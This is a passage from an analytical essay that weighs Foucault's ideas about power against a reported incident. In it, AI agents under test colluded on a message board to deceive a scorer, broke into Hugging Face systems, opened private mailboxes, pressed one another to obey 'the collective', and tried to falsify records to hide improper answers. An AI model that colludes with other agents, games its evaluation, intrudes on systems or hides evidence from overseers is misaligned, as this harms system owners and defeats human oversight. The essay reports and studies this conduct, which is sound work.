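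So the attack had several strategists of limited scope, and no single one behind it. The agents shared the wider aim of deceiving the scorer and said so constantly, whereas few people formulate the aims of Foucault's strategies. In that respect the agents were not much like the employers of Mulhouse. They were more like a volunteer movement whose organisers come and go. Anyone who relies on keeping agents separate should worry about how fast this movement formed. Within four days, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were sharing information and dividing up work, and some sacrificed their own tasks for the group.

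The agents' shared training probably helped. METR saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed far too compressed to make sense, perhaps because the sender was a copy of the same model or a similar one. Two agents also set up personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without one copying the other. OpenAI found that a training run behind the main model had rewarded improvised communication between agents, and that the more serious cases became more frequent during training. OpenAI had not wanted this, so the habit came from a single source without anyone planning it.

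However, when OpenAI later ran similar tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100, so the habit was not a fixed aim. Whoever writes such instructions therefore has a lot of influence over whether copies of a model behave like a bloc.

The two reports seem to disagree about whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI writes that the collective "successfully completed its objectives", while METR says that by 13 July the agents had found no general way to deceive the scorer. Both can be right if OpenAI means getting into Hugging Face's systems. METR's answer matters more for the question of a strategist, because the attack was only a means of deceiving the scorer. METR's conclusions are uncertain in places, since it had to rely heavily on AI systems to read so much material.

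### What stands in the way

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner can never collect all the knowledge an economy uses, because much of it concerns particular places and moments and is known only to the people there. AI agents could collect more of it than any ministry did, especially if they work where it arises. But some of what they collect may be false. The agents on the message board pooled what they knew for days and still built their main projects around a check that did not exist. A planner for a whole society would face many more questions about what is true, and people would have reasons to mislead it.

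Rivalry is another obstacle. Different companies own different models and sell them to customers who want different things. An agent that tried to arrange a town's housing for one landlord would face agents working for other landlords, the tenants and the council. Rivalry protects people less if the rivals find it profitable to cooperate, as the pricing agents did.

Agents also depend on buildings, electricity, networks and accounts that people control. Hugging Face ended what was left of the attack by cutting off the agents' access. But such control only helps if somebody uses it in time. In late June, after an alert about agents misusing the same shared software, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. An agent that people could switch off may still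 act as a strategist until they do.

Copies of a model do not necessarily form a single will. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, and wrote "We should obey collective." Then it tried to delay for two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its word. Foucault, who spoke of "sub-individuals", would not have been surprised to find such a conflict even inside one agent. Agents also impersonated one another, sometimes by accident, and at least 19 of them began to use digital signatures to prove who had sent a message. A bloc of copies, like a bloc of people, needs ways to settle disputes and establish trust. Better ways of doing this would make a strategist more likely, though the strategist might be the group rather than any one agent.

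Foucault raised a different doubt in "The Eye of Power", his conversation with Michelle Perrot about Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a prison design in which the cells form a ring around a tower. An inspector in the tower can see every prisoner, but the prisoners can't see whether he is there, so they have to behave as if he always were. Foucault said that this machine catches those who exercise power as well as those subject to it, and that nobody owns it. Even the inspector, who might seem to be the strategist, has to do his job properly because others can inspect him.

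The Hugging Face incident closely resembles the Panopticon. The agents spent days worrying about an inspector who would read their records, but there was no such inspector. The agent that sent out hundreds of assignments shared this worry. It had already seen its answer by improper means, so it expected to fail and was looking for a way to hide the evidence. Bentham meant the Panopticon to make people behave better, but the agents reacted to the supposed inspection by trying to falsify their records.

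"The Eye of Power" is a good argument against a sovereign who is above everything, but a poor one against a strategist, who can be caught in the machine like everyone else. The coordinating agent in this case was caught in it and still directed a good deal of what the others did. Foucault himself granted in that conversation that not everyone in the machine has an equal position.

### Three scenarios

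These obstacles are strongest when many agents compete, roughly as they do now. They would be weaker if a large bloc of agents worked together, either because one company or government directed them or because they had found ways to cooperate on their own. The agents on the message board were a small, short-lived bloc of this kind. A single dominant system, able to steer most institutions at once, is much more speculative, and it is the case where Tarsney's argument about power would be most predictive.

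In the table, the bloc and the dominant system are assumed to meet the dependence requirement, meaning that the pattern would change if their aims changed. If they did not meet it, they would only be very large participants.

| Scenario | Empirical finding: nobody directs the network | Rule of method: do not start by looking for a headquarters | Conceptual truth: power exists only in relations |
|---|---|---|---|
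| Many rival agents | Still true of the whole, though single strategies may have authors | Still useful, provided that researchers also read the agents' recorded plans | Untouched |
| A large coordinated bloc | True of the entire network, false of the institutions the bloc arranges | Useful outside the bloc; inside it, researchers should ask who sets the aim | Untouched, since the bloc is one party to many relations |
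| One dominant system | False from then on, though still true of the nineteenth century | Misleading about the main pattern, useful for exceptions and local resistance | Untouched while people can respond; where they no longer can, Foucault would not call it a power relation |
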